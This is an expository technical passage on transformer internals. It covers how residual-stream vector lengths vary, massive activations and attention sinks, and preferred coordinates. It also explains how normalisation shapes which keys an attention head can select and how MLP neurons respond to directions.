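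A bigger problem is that the prompts are reworded versions of short questions, and the examples in the preprint all end with the words "Final answer:". The measurement therefore compares one kind of token in very similar contexts and gives little information about how lengths vary along a text. After Guda removed the direction of the predicted token, the differences between vectors in this prompt set had an effective dimension of only about 4. If the vectors had no shared component, an effective dimension of 4 would give a spread in length of about 35 per cent. The observed spread of 3 per cent probably comes more from a long component common to all the vectors than from concentration across thousands of independent directions. Guda's other explanation, that normalisation layers constrain the stream's length, does not fit Pre-Norm models, where normalisation acts on a copy of the stream.

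The spread in vector length is larger on more varied text. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measured it in seven models on ten collections of text, including news, stories, code and biomedical questions. At three quarters of the network's depth, the spread at the last prompt token averaged 6 to 9 per cent in the Llama and Qwen models, and ranged from 4.5 to 14.6 per cent on single collections. A spread of 8 per cent corresponds to an effective dimension of about 80 under the zero-mean formula. In every model, the spread was lowest after the last block.

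| Model | Last prompt token | Generated tokens | All prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8.0% | 12.5% | 140.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 8.8% | 89.6% | 126.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 8.8% | 15.7% | 149.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 7.2% | 11.0% | 478.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 52.7% | 21.1% | 99.6% |

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports a second independent measurement, on 5,918 question–answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. In the later layers, the spread in vector length at the last token was at most 8.5 per cent in the paper's four main models and 14.6 per cent across all eight. These results agree well with Aparin and Gaintseva's figures for Llama and Qwen.

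The Gemma results are harder to explain. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that Gemma 2 9B has such a large spread because of where it normalises, and Gemma 2 models do normalise each layer's output as well as its input. But Gemma 2 2B has the same arrangement, and its spread on TruthfulQA was between 5.4 and 12.8 per cent, while the 9B model's was 51 per cent on questions from the same benchmark, so the placement of the normalisation can hardly be the whole explanation. Even the 2B model's lowest figure, 5.4 per cent, is above the 3.6 per cent that Guda found for a Gemma model of that size, which is further evidence that the reworded questions made lengths look more uniform than they usually are.

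Using a single length per layer for the generated tokens of most instruction-tuned models therefore gives an error of roughly 10 to 15 per cent, which is tolerable for a rough account of turning angles. (A small arithmetic model discussed later has a spread of about ±20 per cent.) The figures above 100 per cent in the last column have a different cause.

### The first token and massive activations

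One very long vector is enough to produce a large relative spread. If 99 of 100 tokens have vectors of length 1 and the other has a vector of length 14, the mean length is 1.13 and the standard deviation is 1.29, which gives a relative spread of 114 per cent.

The factor of 14 is realistic. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) followed the first token through Llama 3.2 3B in eight prompts, each starting with the tokenizer's beginning-of-text marker. The marker's vector had length 1.13 as an embedding, 20 after the first block and 594 by block 5, and then stayed between 593 and 595 up to block 20. In Mistral 7B it reached 265. Both values are about 14 times the typical length at later positions in the same layer. The ratio can be far higher in early layers, where other vectors are still short. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports a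 peak ratio of 310 for Llama 3.1 8B, at layer 2, but only 11 for Gemma 3 12B.

Tokens other than the marker can also get very long vectors when they come first. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, put each token in LLaMA 7B's vocabulary alone at the start of a text, and the vast majority got very long vectors. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, ran the same kind of test on seven Llama and Qwen models. In each model, more than 98 per cent of the vocabulary got such vectors in first position, though the same tokens rarely did elsewhere. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training.

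Nearly all of the extra length comes from a handful of coordinates, which researchers call massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) quotes a common definition that requires a coordinate to exceed 100 in absolute value and to be at least 1,000 times the median, although small models show the same pattern at lower values. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found a coordinate of 17,536 at the first token in Pythia 410M.

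Sun and colleagues found that one or two early MLP layers write these values into the stream. The middle layers typically add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller to the same coordinates, so the large values persist. Near the end of the network, one or a few layers cancel them by writing values of similar size and opposite sign. These layers can cancel the large values exactly because their size barely changes from prompt to prompt. In Llama 3.2 3B, the first token's vector length was the same across all eight prompts.

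In Llama 2 7B, the early MLP layer amplifies one direction of its input. The MLP layers of Llama models multiply two linear functions of the input, one of which first passes through a nonlinearity. The nonlinearity leaves these particular inputs almost unchanged, so the output in an affected coordinate is roughly quadratic in the input z. Sun and colleagues found that the term λ(s·z)² dominates this output, where λ is a large constant for that coordinate and s is a unit vector that is nearly the same for all affected coordinates. Since z has length √d, this term equals λd cos²φ, where φ is the angle between z and s. The output is huge if z points close to s and small for most other inputs. Because the affected coordinates share s, they grow together and in nearly fixed proportions.

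The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention layer applies the same linear map to it regardless of the rest of the text, and in the early layers this map moves it towards s. Full stops and line breaks sometimes move towards s in the same way, because early heads at those positions put most of their attention weight on the token itself. This is one reason removing the first position doesn't always remove every outlier.

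### How a long vector serves attention sinks

Normalisation removes the extra length but keeps its effect on direction. Suppose the large coordinates form a fixed vector perpendicular to the remaining, token-specific part and 14 times as long. The whole vector then points within about 4° of the fixed one. Two such tokens with unrelated remaining parts have a cosine similarity of about 0.995, so normalisation maps them to almost the same point on the sphere. Sun and colleagues found this in Llama 2 7B, where different tokens with massive activations had cosine similarities close to 1 after the early MLP layer.

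A constant input is useful to attention heads because the weights that a head assigns to the available tokens must add up to one, even when no token is relevant. In that case, many heads put most of their weight on the first token, which is visible from every later position. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each available token, and both are linear functions of normalised stream vectors. If the first token's normalised vector is nearly constant, so is its key, and training can align the head's queries with that key. The first token then gets most of the weight unless another token matches the query better. If the sink's value vector is also small, the head adds almost nothing to the stream.

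The sink depends on the first token's direction, so the sphere picture describes each attention layer correctly here. The first token's large vector length helps keep that direction fixed between layers. A tangential contribution of length 5 turns a vector of length 594 by half a degree, but turns one of length 42, the typical length elsewhere in that layer, by almost 7°.

However, sinks do not require massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and varied the normalisation. In the table, the sink ratio measures how strongly attention concentrates on sinks, and lower perplexity means better predictions.

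| Training set-up | Largest coordinate | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-Norm | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Pre-Norm without weight decay | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |
| Inputs and outputs normalised | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Outputs, queries and keys normalised | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| Bounded function of each coordinate instead of normalisation | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

In the last three set-ups the massive activations shrank by a factor of seven or more but the sinks stayed, so heads evidently have other ways to produce a stable default. Sun and colleagues report that adding gates to the attention layer, which scale down a head's output depending on the current token, nearly eliminated both sinks and massive activations with little increase in perplexity. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* found that gating reduced the largest coordinate in Pythia 410M from 17,536 to 378. GPT-2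 models without LayerNorm, covered later, provide another comparison of first-token lengths.

If sinks can exist without massive activations, training may make these values so large for another reason. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that massive activations regulate training. A token that many later tokens attend to receives gradients from all of them. Passing back through a normalisation layer divides a gradient by the normalisation scale, so a longer vector receives a smaller gradient. McClendon and colleagues tested this relation by deleting large coordinates one at a time. The product of the gradient's size and the vector's root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, as expected if the gradient is inversely proportional to length. This confirms the algebra, but it isn't evidence that training enlarges the vector in order to reduce its gradient. McClendon and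 colleagues also found that weight decay limits the growth, which is consistent with the value of 12,275 that Sun and colleagues got without it.

Another proposal is that massive activations give the model a stable channel that doesn't depend on the text. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested this by adding a second stream that layers could write to but not erase. The massive activations remained. This is evidence against the idea that they make up for the lack of such a stream, although the model might not have learned to use the new stream that way.

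### Preferred coordinates

Massive activations are also odd because they line up with individual coordinates. In a Pre-Norm model with RMSNorm, once the gains are folded into the weight matrices, applying the same rotation to every stream vector and adjusting the matrices that read from and write to the stream leaves the outputs unchanged. The architecture therefore treats all coordinates alike, and one would expect a feature to be spread over many of them, with about 1/√d of its length in each.

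In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and d = 1,280. They measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance. It equals 3 for a Gaussian distribution and is higher when a few values are extreme. The coordinates of a random direction look like Gaussian draws, so a stream with no preferred coordinates should have a kurtosis near 3. The trained model's kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same vectors, which showed that the extreme values were aligned with the coordinates.

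LayerNorm is not the main cause of the extreme coordinates, although it seemed a likely one because its mean subtraction and its separate gain for each coordinate both depend on the coordinate system. When the model instead used a version of RMSNorm with one gain for the whole vector, it performed as well as before and its coordinates were, if anything, more extreme.

They then tested whether limited numerical precision was responsible. Rotating the trained model changed its loss less than changing the random seed did. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. With one rotation shared by all layers, the stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates the layers computed in. With a different rotation for each layer, the extreme values almost vanished. Both models performed about as well as the original, so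 a transformer doesn't need preferred coordinates to work.

That left Adam, the optimiser that trained the model. Adam scales each weight's update by that weight's own gradient history, so its behaviour depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only provisionally, because they had eliminated the alternatives but had not trained a model with a different optimiser. Later work supports them. McClendon and colleagues cite a 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens with an optimiser chosen to avoid preferred coordinates, that had none of the usual outliers. In their own measurements, the raw gradients were far too weak to keep the large coordinates from shrinking under weight decay, but Adam's rescaling made them strong enough. Chance determined which coordinates became large. Three training runs of Pythia 410M with different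 random seeds had none of their top three coordinates in common, and in the run they followed closely, the eventual top three had settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

Preferred coordinates undermine the assumption of Gaussian coordinates behind the 1.1 per cent figure. They do not make the sphere approximation wrong, because a rotation changes neither lengths nor angles. For independent coordinates whose values vary across tokens with kurtosis κ, the relative spread of length is about √((κ − 1)/(4d)), which equals 1/√(2d) at κ = 3. With κ = 100 and d = 4,096, it is 7.8 per cent. Elhage and colleagues computed kurtosis across the coordinates of one token, whereas κ describes how one coordinate varies between tokens, so their values can't be used directly in the formula. For example, a coordinate with the same large value for every token raises their kurtosis but adds nothing to the spread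 of length.

### Measuring the spread in a particular model

The spread depends on the model, the layer, the position and the text, so it is safer to measure it than to assume it. The calculation is short. Run the model on text like the text under study, record the length of every token's vector after each block, and set the first position aside. Then compute, for each layer ℓ,

spread(ℓ) = standard deviation of ‖hᵢ‖ over i > 0, divided by the mean of ‖hᵢ‖ over i > 0,

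where i = 0 is the first token. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) uses this form for a different set of vectors, the ones that attention heads average. It treats their lengths as constant after the first position and models the first token separately.

Including the first token can change a conclusion. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* compares a measure of how much depth a model uses with a reference value. Llama 3.1 8B was 24 per cent below the reference with the first token included and 41 per cent below with it excluded. Gemma 3 12B appeared to be 17 per cent above the reference, but rescaling every token's vector to the same length was alone enough to move it below.

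Plotting length against position and comparing the maximum with the median also reveals any full stops or line breaks with massive activations. Computing the spread across prompts at a fixed position, and then across positions within a prompt, separates differences between texts from differences between tokens. If the spread is 10 per cent, replacing each length with the layer's average changes a typical small turning angle by about a tenth. The first token needs its own length at each layer. This is easy to supply when every text begins with the same marker, because the marker's vector is then the same in every prompt.

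## Attention on normalised inputs: which tokens a head can select

Tokens' stream vectors at one layer can differ greatly in length, but an attention layer in a Pre-Norm model receives them all at the same length. Up to ε, the tokens a head attends to and the information it takes from them depend only on the vectors' directions and the head's weights.

### The score as a function of two directions

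Fold the normalisation's gain and bias into the head's weights, as before. Let zᵢ be the normalised vector of the current token and zⱼ that of an available token, each of length √d. The head multiplies zᵢ by a matrix W_Q to get a query and zⱼ by a matrix W_K to get a key. Both have d_h coordinates, where d_h is 64 in GPT-2 XL and 128 in Llama 3 8B. The score of token j is their dot product divided by √d_h:

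sᵢⱼ = (W_Q zᵢ)·(W_K zⱼ)/√d_h = zᵢᵀ A zⱼ, where A = W_Qᵀ W_K/√d_h.

This is a bilinear form, meaning that it is linear in each vector when the other stays fixed. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ).

Biases in the query and key maps add further terms to the scores, which *Traveling Words* derives. A term that depends only on the query raises all of that query's scores equally, so it cancels in the softmax. A term that depends only on the key raises the scores of keys near a fixed direction, for every query. Many current models also rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions in the text. The matrix A then varies with the distance between the two tokens, but the rotations don't change the lengths of the queries and keys.

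Since zᵢ and zⱼ have length √d, no score can exceed d‖A‖ in absolute value, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches a vector. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar bound on the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores. That bound is proportional to the lengths of the input vectors and to the largest stretching factors of W_Q and W_K. Normalisation fixes the input lengths, so a longer residual-stream vector cannot make a head more selective, and only larger weights can raise the bound. For example, if two tokens score 2 and 0, their attention weights are 88 and 12 per cent, and doubling A changes these to 98 and 2 per cent.

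The spread also limits how much attention one token can get in a long text. With n tokens and a spread of δ, no weight can exceed e^δ/n. Veličković and colleagues ran Gemma 2B on about 4,000 tokens of code and found spreads between 2.3 and 14.8, averaging 5.7. If these scores enter the softmax without further scaling, a head with the average spread can give one token at most about 7 per cent of its attention, while the head with the largest spread could give one token over 99 per cent. They also trained a small model to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its head concentrated on the right item at those sizes, but its attention became more diffuse as they repeatedly doubled the number of items.

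Normalisation fixes the length of zⱼ, but the length of the key W_K zⱼ still depends on how much W_K stretches or shrinks vectors in the direction of zⱼ. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) shows that short queries or keys keep every attention weight close to 1/n.

In several current models, attention scores are much lower than the query and key lengths would allow, because the vectors are poorly aligned. *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that these lengths are often around 15 to 20 in models with d_h = 128, so a perfectly aligned pair would score between 20 and 35. In practice, excluding the first token, even the best-matching pairs have small cosines. In Llama 3.1 8B, the mean query and the mean key point in broadly opposite directions, with cosines between −0.58 and −0.73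 at the four layers the paper reports. In Qwen3 8B, they are closer to perpendicular, with cosines between −0.15 and 0.07.

*KeyDiff* (2025) found that most scores are small and almost always negative, and that the keys with large attention weights are the ones that point towards the mean query. This fits the earlier account of attention sinks, in which the first token's key lines up with a head's queries.

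### Attending to every token equally

Some computations, such as counting, need an equal average over all tokens. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, by Brody, Alon and Yahav, argues that LayerNorm makes this easier by subtracting the mean. Token j's score is the dot product of zⱼ with the effective query v = Aᵀzᵢ. Subtracting the mean makes every LayerNorm output, before gain and bias, perpendicular to the all-ones vector. If the effective query is parallel to that vector, every token gets a score of zero and the head averages over all of them equally.

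They tested this by training a model with one layer, one head and d = 8 to output the most frequent class in sequences of 50 tokens drawn from 20 classes. They trained it ten times with ordinary LayerNorm and ten times with a version that didn't subtract the mean, which took three times as many steps to converge. In the runs with ordinary LayerNorm, the effective queries turned towards the all-ones direction during training.

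Both versions eventually learned the task, so mean subtraction helps a head learn equal attention but isn't necessary for it. It probably matters less in large models, because their heads have other ways to produce a zero score. *Traveling Words* points out that A has rank at most d_h, so when d_h is smaller than d, some inputs give an effective query of zero. In GPT-2 XL, these inputs form a subspace with at least 1,536 of the 1,600 dimensions. The test model's single head would normally have d_h = d = 8, so no such subspace has to exist. Brody and colleagues say that the effects they describe are less evident in larger models. Llama models use RMSNorm, which omits the subtraction.

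### Unselectable keys

The other half of their argument concerns rescaling. A key is unselectable if no query can give it the highest score. This depends on the convex hull of the other keys, the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights that sum to one. In two dimensions, the hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the keys.

If a key k is a weighted average Σλₗkₗ of other keys, then its score for any query is the same weighted average of their scores. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so no query can rank k above all the others. Brody and colleagues prove that if k lies in the interior of the keys' convex hull, then for every nonzero query some other key scores strictly higher.

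If the keys are distinct vectors of the same length r, and so lie on a sphere, each key has at least one query that selects it. A query equal to a key k gives k a score of r², and gives any other key a lower score of r² cos φ, where φ is the angle between that key and k. Every key remains selectable after a gain and a bias are applied, as long as no gain is zero, because the operation is then invertible and preserves weighted averages.

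Brody and colleagues trained four-layer language models, with and without rescaling, on Wikipedia text for 50,000 steps, using GPT-2's architecture but only eight dimensions. They then ran the models on 1,000 examples from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and counted the unselectable vectors. The exact test for unselectability came from *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022), which studies the same condition for a model's output classes.

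| Vectors tested | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention inputs, model without rescaling | 51.0% | 32.2% | 34.7% | 36.8% |
| Stream before LayerNorm, ordinary model | 44.8% | 28.5% | 22.3% | 26.1% |
| Attention inputs, ordinary model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model without rescaling also had higher training and test loss. On film reviews, its unselectable tokens included "talent", "power" and "offensive", words that matter for judging whether a review is favourable.

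These percentages reflect how narrow the models are. In eight dimensions, a few hundred points can easily surround another point, but in thousands of dimensions this is very unlikely, and Brody and colleagues expect rescaling to be less useful at that width. *Low-Rank Softmax* cites an earlier finding that the corresponding effect for output words starts to weaken once their vectors have 200 dimensions.

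### What a head loses by projecting

The guarantee covers the d-dimensional vectors that enter the attention layer. Brody and colleagues call zⱼ itself the "key", rather than W_K zⱼ, and their theorem allows any d-dimensional vector as the query. But a real head's effective queries all lie in a subspace of at most d_h dimensions, so the query that points straight at zⱼ is usually unavailable. Equivalently, the head compares the projected keys W_K zⱼ, whose lengths differ.

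Projecting a sphere into fewer dimensions produces a solid ellipsoid, just as the shadow of a hollow ball is a filled disc. Keys can therefore land in the interior, surrounded by other keys. Take three unit vectors, (1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a head that keeps only the first two coordinates. The projected keys are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0), so the third lies exactly midway between the others. A query (a, b) gives them scores of a, −a and 0 (leaving out the constant 1/√d_h), and the third token's attention weight is

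1 / (eᵃ + e⁻ᵃ + 1).

No query can give the third token more than one third of the attention, which it gets at a = 0. Before the projection, a head could have selected this token with the three-dimensional query (0, 0, 5), which gives it 98.7 per cent.

More generally, if a key is the plain average of m others, its attention weight cannot exceed 1/(m + 1). The exponential function is convex, so the exponential of an average score is at most the average of the exponentials. The token's weight is therefore at most the average weight of the m others.

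Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, describe how a fixed set of keys divides the space of possible queries into polyhedral cells, where all queries in a cell give the same key the highest score. A query q lies in the cell of the key kⱼ that minimises ‖q − kⱼ‖² − ‖kⱼ‖², so the cells form a power diagram. The term −‖kⱼ‖² favours long keys, so a short key among longer ones can have an empty cell, which means no query can select it. If all keys have the same length, this term is constant and the query selects the key with the largest cosine. The full transformer that Su and Liu analyse has no normalisation, but this result holds for any given keys, so it also applies to heads in normalised models.

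How often real heads meet this limit depends on how many dimensions their keys occupy. As a rough estimate, suppose the keys are Gaussian with equal variance in D dimensions. In a text of 8,000 tokens, a typical key falls inside the hull of the others if D is below about ten and outside if D is larger. Head dimensions of 64 and 128 are far above that threshold, but the keys may not vary in every dimension. *Loki* (2024) analysed the keys of 11 models, from TinyLlama 1.1B to Mixtral 8x22B, and found that they consistently occupy fewer than d_h dimensions. Unselectable keys are therefore most likely in heads whose keys vary in only a few directions. Other heads in the same layer have different projections, so they may still be able to select a token that one head cannot.

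### Normalising queries and keys

QK-Norm normalises each query and key inside each head, after the projection. The original version, introduced in *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020), divides each one by its length, so that their dot product is a cosine. Cosines range only from −1 to 1, which is too narrow for sharp attention. In a text of 1,000 tokens, no token could receive more than 0.7 per cent of the attention, so the method multiplies the cosines by a learned number. Combined with three other normalisation techniques, it improved translation on five language pairs by an average of 0.93 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

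Recent versions of query-key normalisation use RMSNorm with learned gains. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 normalise each head separately. OLMo 2 normalises all heads together, which fixes their combined length but not the length in any single head.

Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QK-Normed MLA*, split the normalised score into separate factors. In the notation used here, and with the QK-Norm gains folded into A, the score becomes

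sᵢⱼ = zᵢᵀ A zⱼ / (Sᵢ Tⱼ),

where Sᵢ is the root mean square of the query before normalisation and Tⱼ is that of the key. Dividing by Sᵢ rescales all of one query's scores equally. This changes how sharply the head attends but not the order of the tokens. Dividing by Tⱼ can change the order, because it removes the advantage of long keys.

QK-Norm places the keys on a sphere in the head's own d_h-dimensional space before the gains are applied. The head can therefore select any key with a distinct direction in that space, which restores the guarantee in the space where the head compares tokens. QK-Norm cannot recover information that the projection discarded. In the worked example, the third key is zero, so it has no direction to normalise. If the third vector were instead (0, 0.1, 0.995), its projection would be (0, 0.1). This key lies outside the hull of the other two, but its score is small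 unless the query is long. Normalising the key to (0, 1) makes its score ten times higher for the same query.

QK-Norm makes a head somewhat less flexible. Without it, the head can produce a long key for a token that should stand out to many queries, or a short query for a token that should attend broadly. With QK-Norm, it has to do both through the directions of its queries and keys, apart from the limited effect of the gains.

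Developers adopted QK-Norm mainly because very large attention scores can make training unstable. Han and colleagues compared it with QK-Clip, which scales down the query and key weights when the largest score passes a threshold. In 400-million-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, QK-Norm gave a lower training loss and raised average accuracy on eight tasks from 44.75 to 46.33 per cent. When the learning rate was deliberately set too high, the QK-Clip model failed at step 884 while the QK-Norm model kept improving. Han and colleagues caution that the experiments do not show how the methods compare in much larger models.

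In OLMo 2, the normalisation of queries and keys has another effect, because the layers receive the unnormalised stream. Without it, longer stream vectors would produce larger scores. With it, the scores depend only on direction, as they do in a Pre-Norm model, but the values that the heads average still grow with the length of the stream. (A related design, QKV-Norm, normalises the values as well and comes up again with the arithmetic model.)

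### The length of an averaged message

Once a head has set its attention weights, it adds a weighted average to the stream of the current token. Let W_V be the matrix that produces the values and W_O the matrix that maps them back to d dimensions. Ignoring biases, token j offers the message

mⱼ = W_O W_V zⱼ,

and the head adds Σⱼ αᵢⱼmⱼ. The message is a linear function of a normalised vector, so its length does not depend on the length of token j's stream. The first token in Llama 3.2 3B, with a stream vector about 14 times the typical length, does not send a longer message for that reason.

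As *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) sets out, a head's output always lies in the convex hull of the vectors it averages. It can never be longer than the longest message, and it is usually shorter because messages in different directions partly cancel. If the messages are perpendicular and all have length m, Pythagoras's theorem gives the length of their weighted average:

‖Σⱼ αᵢⱼmⱼ‖ = m √(Σⱼ αᵢⱼ²).

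A head that puts all its weight on one token adds a vector of length m, while one that divides its weight equally between four tokens adds a vector of length m/2, because the squares of the four weights add up to 1/4, whose square root is 1/2. If m is 5 and the current token's residual stream vector has length 50, a contribution perpendicular to that vector turns it by 5.7° when the head attends to one token and by 2.9° when it attends equally to four.

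Real messages are not exactly perpendicular, so suppose that every pair has cosine c. The equal average of n messages of length m then has length m√((1 + (n − 1)c)/n), which approaches m√c as n grows. With c = 0.25, averaging over very many tokens still leaves half the original length, and almost all of what remains is the component that the messages share. Diffuse attention thus tends to turn the stream less than focused attention does, but an average of similar messages stays long, and a head that focuses on an attention sink with a small value vector adds almost nothing.

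*On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025) measured this shrinkage in a one-layer, single-head model without residual connections or normalisation. As the input grew from 16 to 16,384 tokens, the coordinates of the attention output varied less between inputs. An equal-weight average of independent messages with mean zero would get 32 times shorter over that range. Normalising the attention output kept its overall variance roughly constant and helped the model handle sequences longer than those in training. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a task in which a model must identify the elements missing from a set.

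Models such as Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 normalise each attention layer's output, which is the sum over all heads. If every head attends diffusely and the sum is short, normalisation lengthens it, but it still points in the direction of the mixture of tokens. In a Pre-Norm model, the length of the sum partly reflects how focused the heads were, so a diffuse mixture has less influence on the stream. Output normalisation removes that difference in length, so the mixture can turn the stream as far as a message from a single token.

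## MLP layers on normalised inputs: thresholds, stretching and folding

An attention layer compares the directions of different tokens. The MLP layer after it processes each token separately, and each neuron compares the token's direction with a fixed direction learned in training.

### A neuron as a cap on the sphere

Take a neuron with the ReLU activation function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Let z be the token's normalised vector, with length √d, and fold the normalisation's gain and bias into the neuron's weight vector w and bias b. The neuron outputs

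ReLU(w·z + b).

The dot product w·z equals √d‖w‖ cos φ, where φ is the angle between w and z. The neuron is therefore active when

cos φ > −b/(√d‖w‖).

The directions that satisfy this condition form a spherical cap, the region of the sphere within a fixed angle of w. If b is −½√d‖w‖, the threshold on the cosine is ½ and the cap extends 60° from w. If b is zero, the cap is a hemisphere. If b is below −√d‖w‖, no direction activates the neuron. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026) use this extreme in *Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization* to build a network that can only compute a constant. The network applies max(0, t − √d) to each coordinate t of an RMSNorm output. No coordinate of a vector of length √d exceeds √d, so the result is always zero.

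A cap of a given angle covers a much smaller fraction of the sphere in high dimensions than in three. A 60° cap covers a quarter of an ordinary sphere, but less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the sphere when d = 1,600, as in GPT-2 XL, because almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to w. The cosine between w and a random direction has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.025. A neuron that is active for about 2 per cent of random directions therefore has a threshold near 0.05 and a cap that extends 87° from w. Real stream vectors are not random, so a narrow cap can still be useful if many of them fall inside it.

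Without normalisation, the input's length r replaces √d in the threshold, so whether a given direction activates the neuron can depend on r. Suppose w has length 1, b is −20, and the input points 60° away from w. The dot product is 15 at length 30, which is too small to overcome the bias, and 30 at length 60, which activates the neuron. Only a neuron with no bias has the same threshold, 90°, at every length.

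GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth version of ReLU, so its caps have blurred edges. GELU's output goes from nearly zero to nearly equal to its input as the input rises from about −2 to 2. With b = 0, ‖w‖ = 1 and d = 1,600, this transition spans about 6° of rotation. A longer weight vector makes the edge sharper.

The fixed length √d also helps determine how nonlinear a smooth neuron is. *nGPT* (2024) describes a transformer whose vectors all have length one. Its neurons use SiLU, another smooth variant of ReLU, which is close to x/2 for small x. The dot product of two random unit vectors has a typical size of only 0.8/√d, so SiLU would be almost linear on such inputs. The model multiplies the dot products by √d to restore the nonlinearity.

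Llama models use gated neurons, each with two weight vectors g and u and no bias. The neuron outputs

SiLU(g·z)(u·z).

This neuron has no single cap. Where g·z is strongly negative, the output is close to zero. Where g·z is large and positive, the output is roughly (g·z)(u·z), so it has the same sign as u·z. Without normalisation, doubling the stream's length would roughly quadruple the neuron's output in that region.

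### One response per direction

A 2023 LessWrong post uses this geometry to argue that LayerNorm makes directions in GPT-2's MLP layers monosemantic, which usually means having a single human-understandable meaning. The post responds to the "polytope lens", an account of networks with piecewise linear activations such as ReLU. Each neuron's threshold is a hyperplane in the input space. The hyperplanes cut the space into polytopes (regions with flat sides), and within each polytope the layer applies one affine map (a linear map plus a constant). A ray from the origin can cross several polytopes, so lengthening a vector could change the map the layer applies to it, and its direction alone would not have a fixed meaning.

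Normalisation sends all vectors along a ray from the origin to the same point on the sphere, so the MLP layer receives the same input for each of them and applies the same affine map. This is what "monosemantic" means in this argument. Opposite vectors lie on different rays, so they count as different directions.

The conclusion is correct under this definition, up to the small effect of ε. It doesn't depend on polytopes, which GELU networks strictly speaking lack, because any function of the normalised vector is constant along each ray from the origin. But a neuron can respond consistently to each direction and still mix two human concepts, for example when its cap contains stream vectors from both legal texts and recipes.

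The argument is also of little use for combinations of features, because adding a second feature changes the direction. Suppose a feature of length 10 points along w, and the neuron's cap extends 60° from w. Adding a perpendicular feature of length 10 turns the vector by 45°, and the neuron stays active. If the second feature has length 20, the angle is 63° and the neuron switches off. The dot product of w with the unnormalised vector is 10 in both cases, so without normalisation the second feature would have no effect on this neuron.

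When the stream is the sum of k perpendicular features of equal length, its cosine with each of them is 1/√k. Four such features give a cosine of 1/2, which puts the vector exactly on the edge of the cap, and a fifth switches the neuron off. If many other features act like random noise, their components along w could cancel, but they would still lengthen the vector, because every perpendicular feature does so whatever its sign. This lengthening would be harmless only if the other features had about the same total length for every token, because training could then set the thresholds to allow for it.

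One argument based on this geometry is that training models without LayerNorm to make them easier to interpret could backfire, because a neuron's response to a direction may then depend on the input vector's length. This is a reasonable concern for neurons with biases, but LayerNorm also has a drawback, since it makes a neuron's response to one feature depend on all the others.

### Stretching and folding

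Normalisation preserves the direction of each vector but bends straight lines into arcs. An affine map followed by normalisation can therefore do things no affine map can do alone. *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, which Eric Winsor wrote in 2022 for the AI safety company Conjecture, describes two such operations, stretching and folding.

Stretching multiplies the first coordinate of each point on the unit circle by 5 and then normalises the result. A point 45° from the horizontal axis moves to 11° from it, and a point at 80° moves to 49°. Most points bunch up near (1, 0) or (−1, 0), so the operation approximates the sign function. In Winsor's example, stretching would reduce a temperature to "hot" or "cold".

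To fold the circle, add a constant vector before normalising:

| Original point | After adding (2, 0) | After normalising |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (0.89, 0.45) |
| (0, −1) | (2, −1) | (0.89, −0.45) |

The two horizontal extremes now coincide, while the points between them land elsewhere. This loosely resembles taking an absolute value, and it could separate very hot and very cold temperatures from typical ones. As the original first coordinate x goes from −1 to 1, the new one, (x + 2)/√(5 + 4x), falls from 1 to 0.87 at x = −½ and then rises back to 1, so its lowest point is off-centre, unlike an absolute value's. The differences are small, but a later linear layer can enlarge them.

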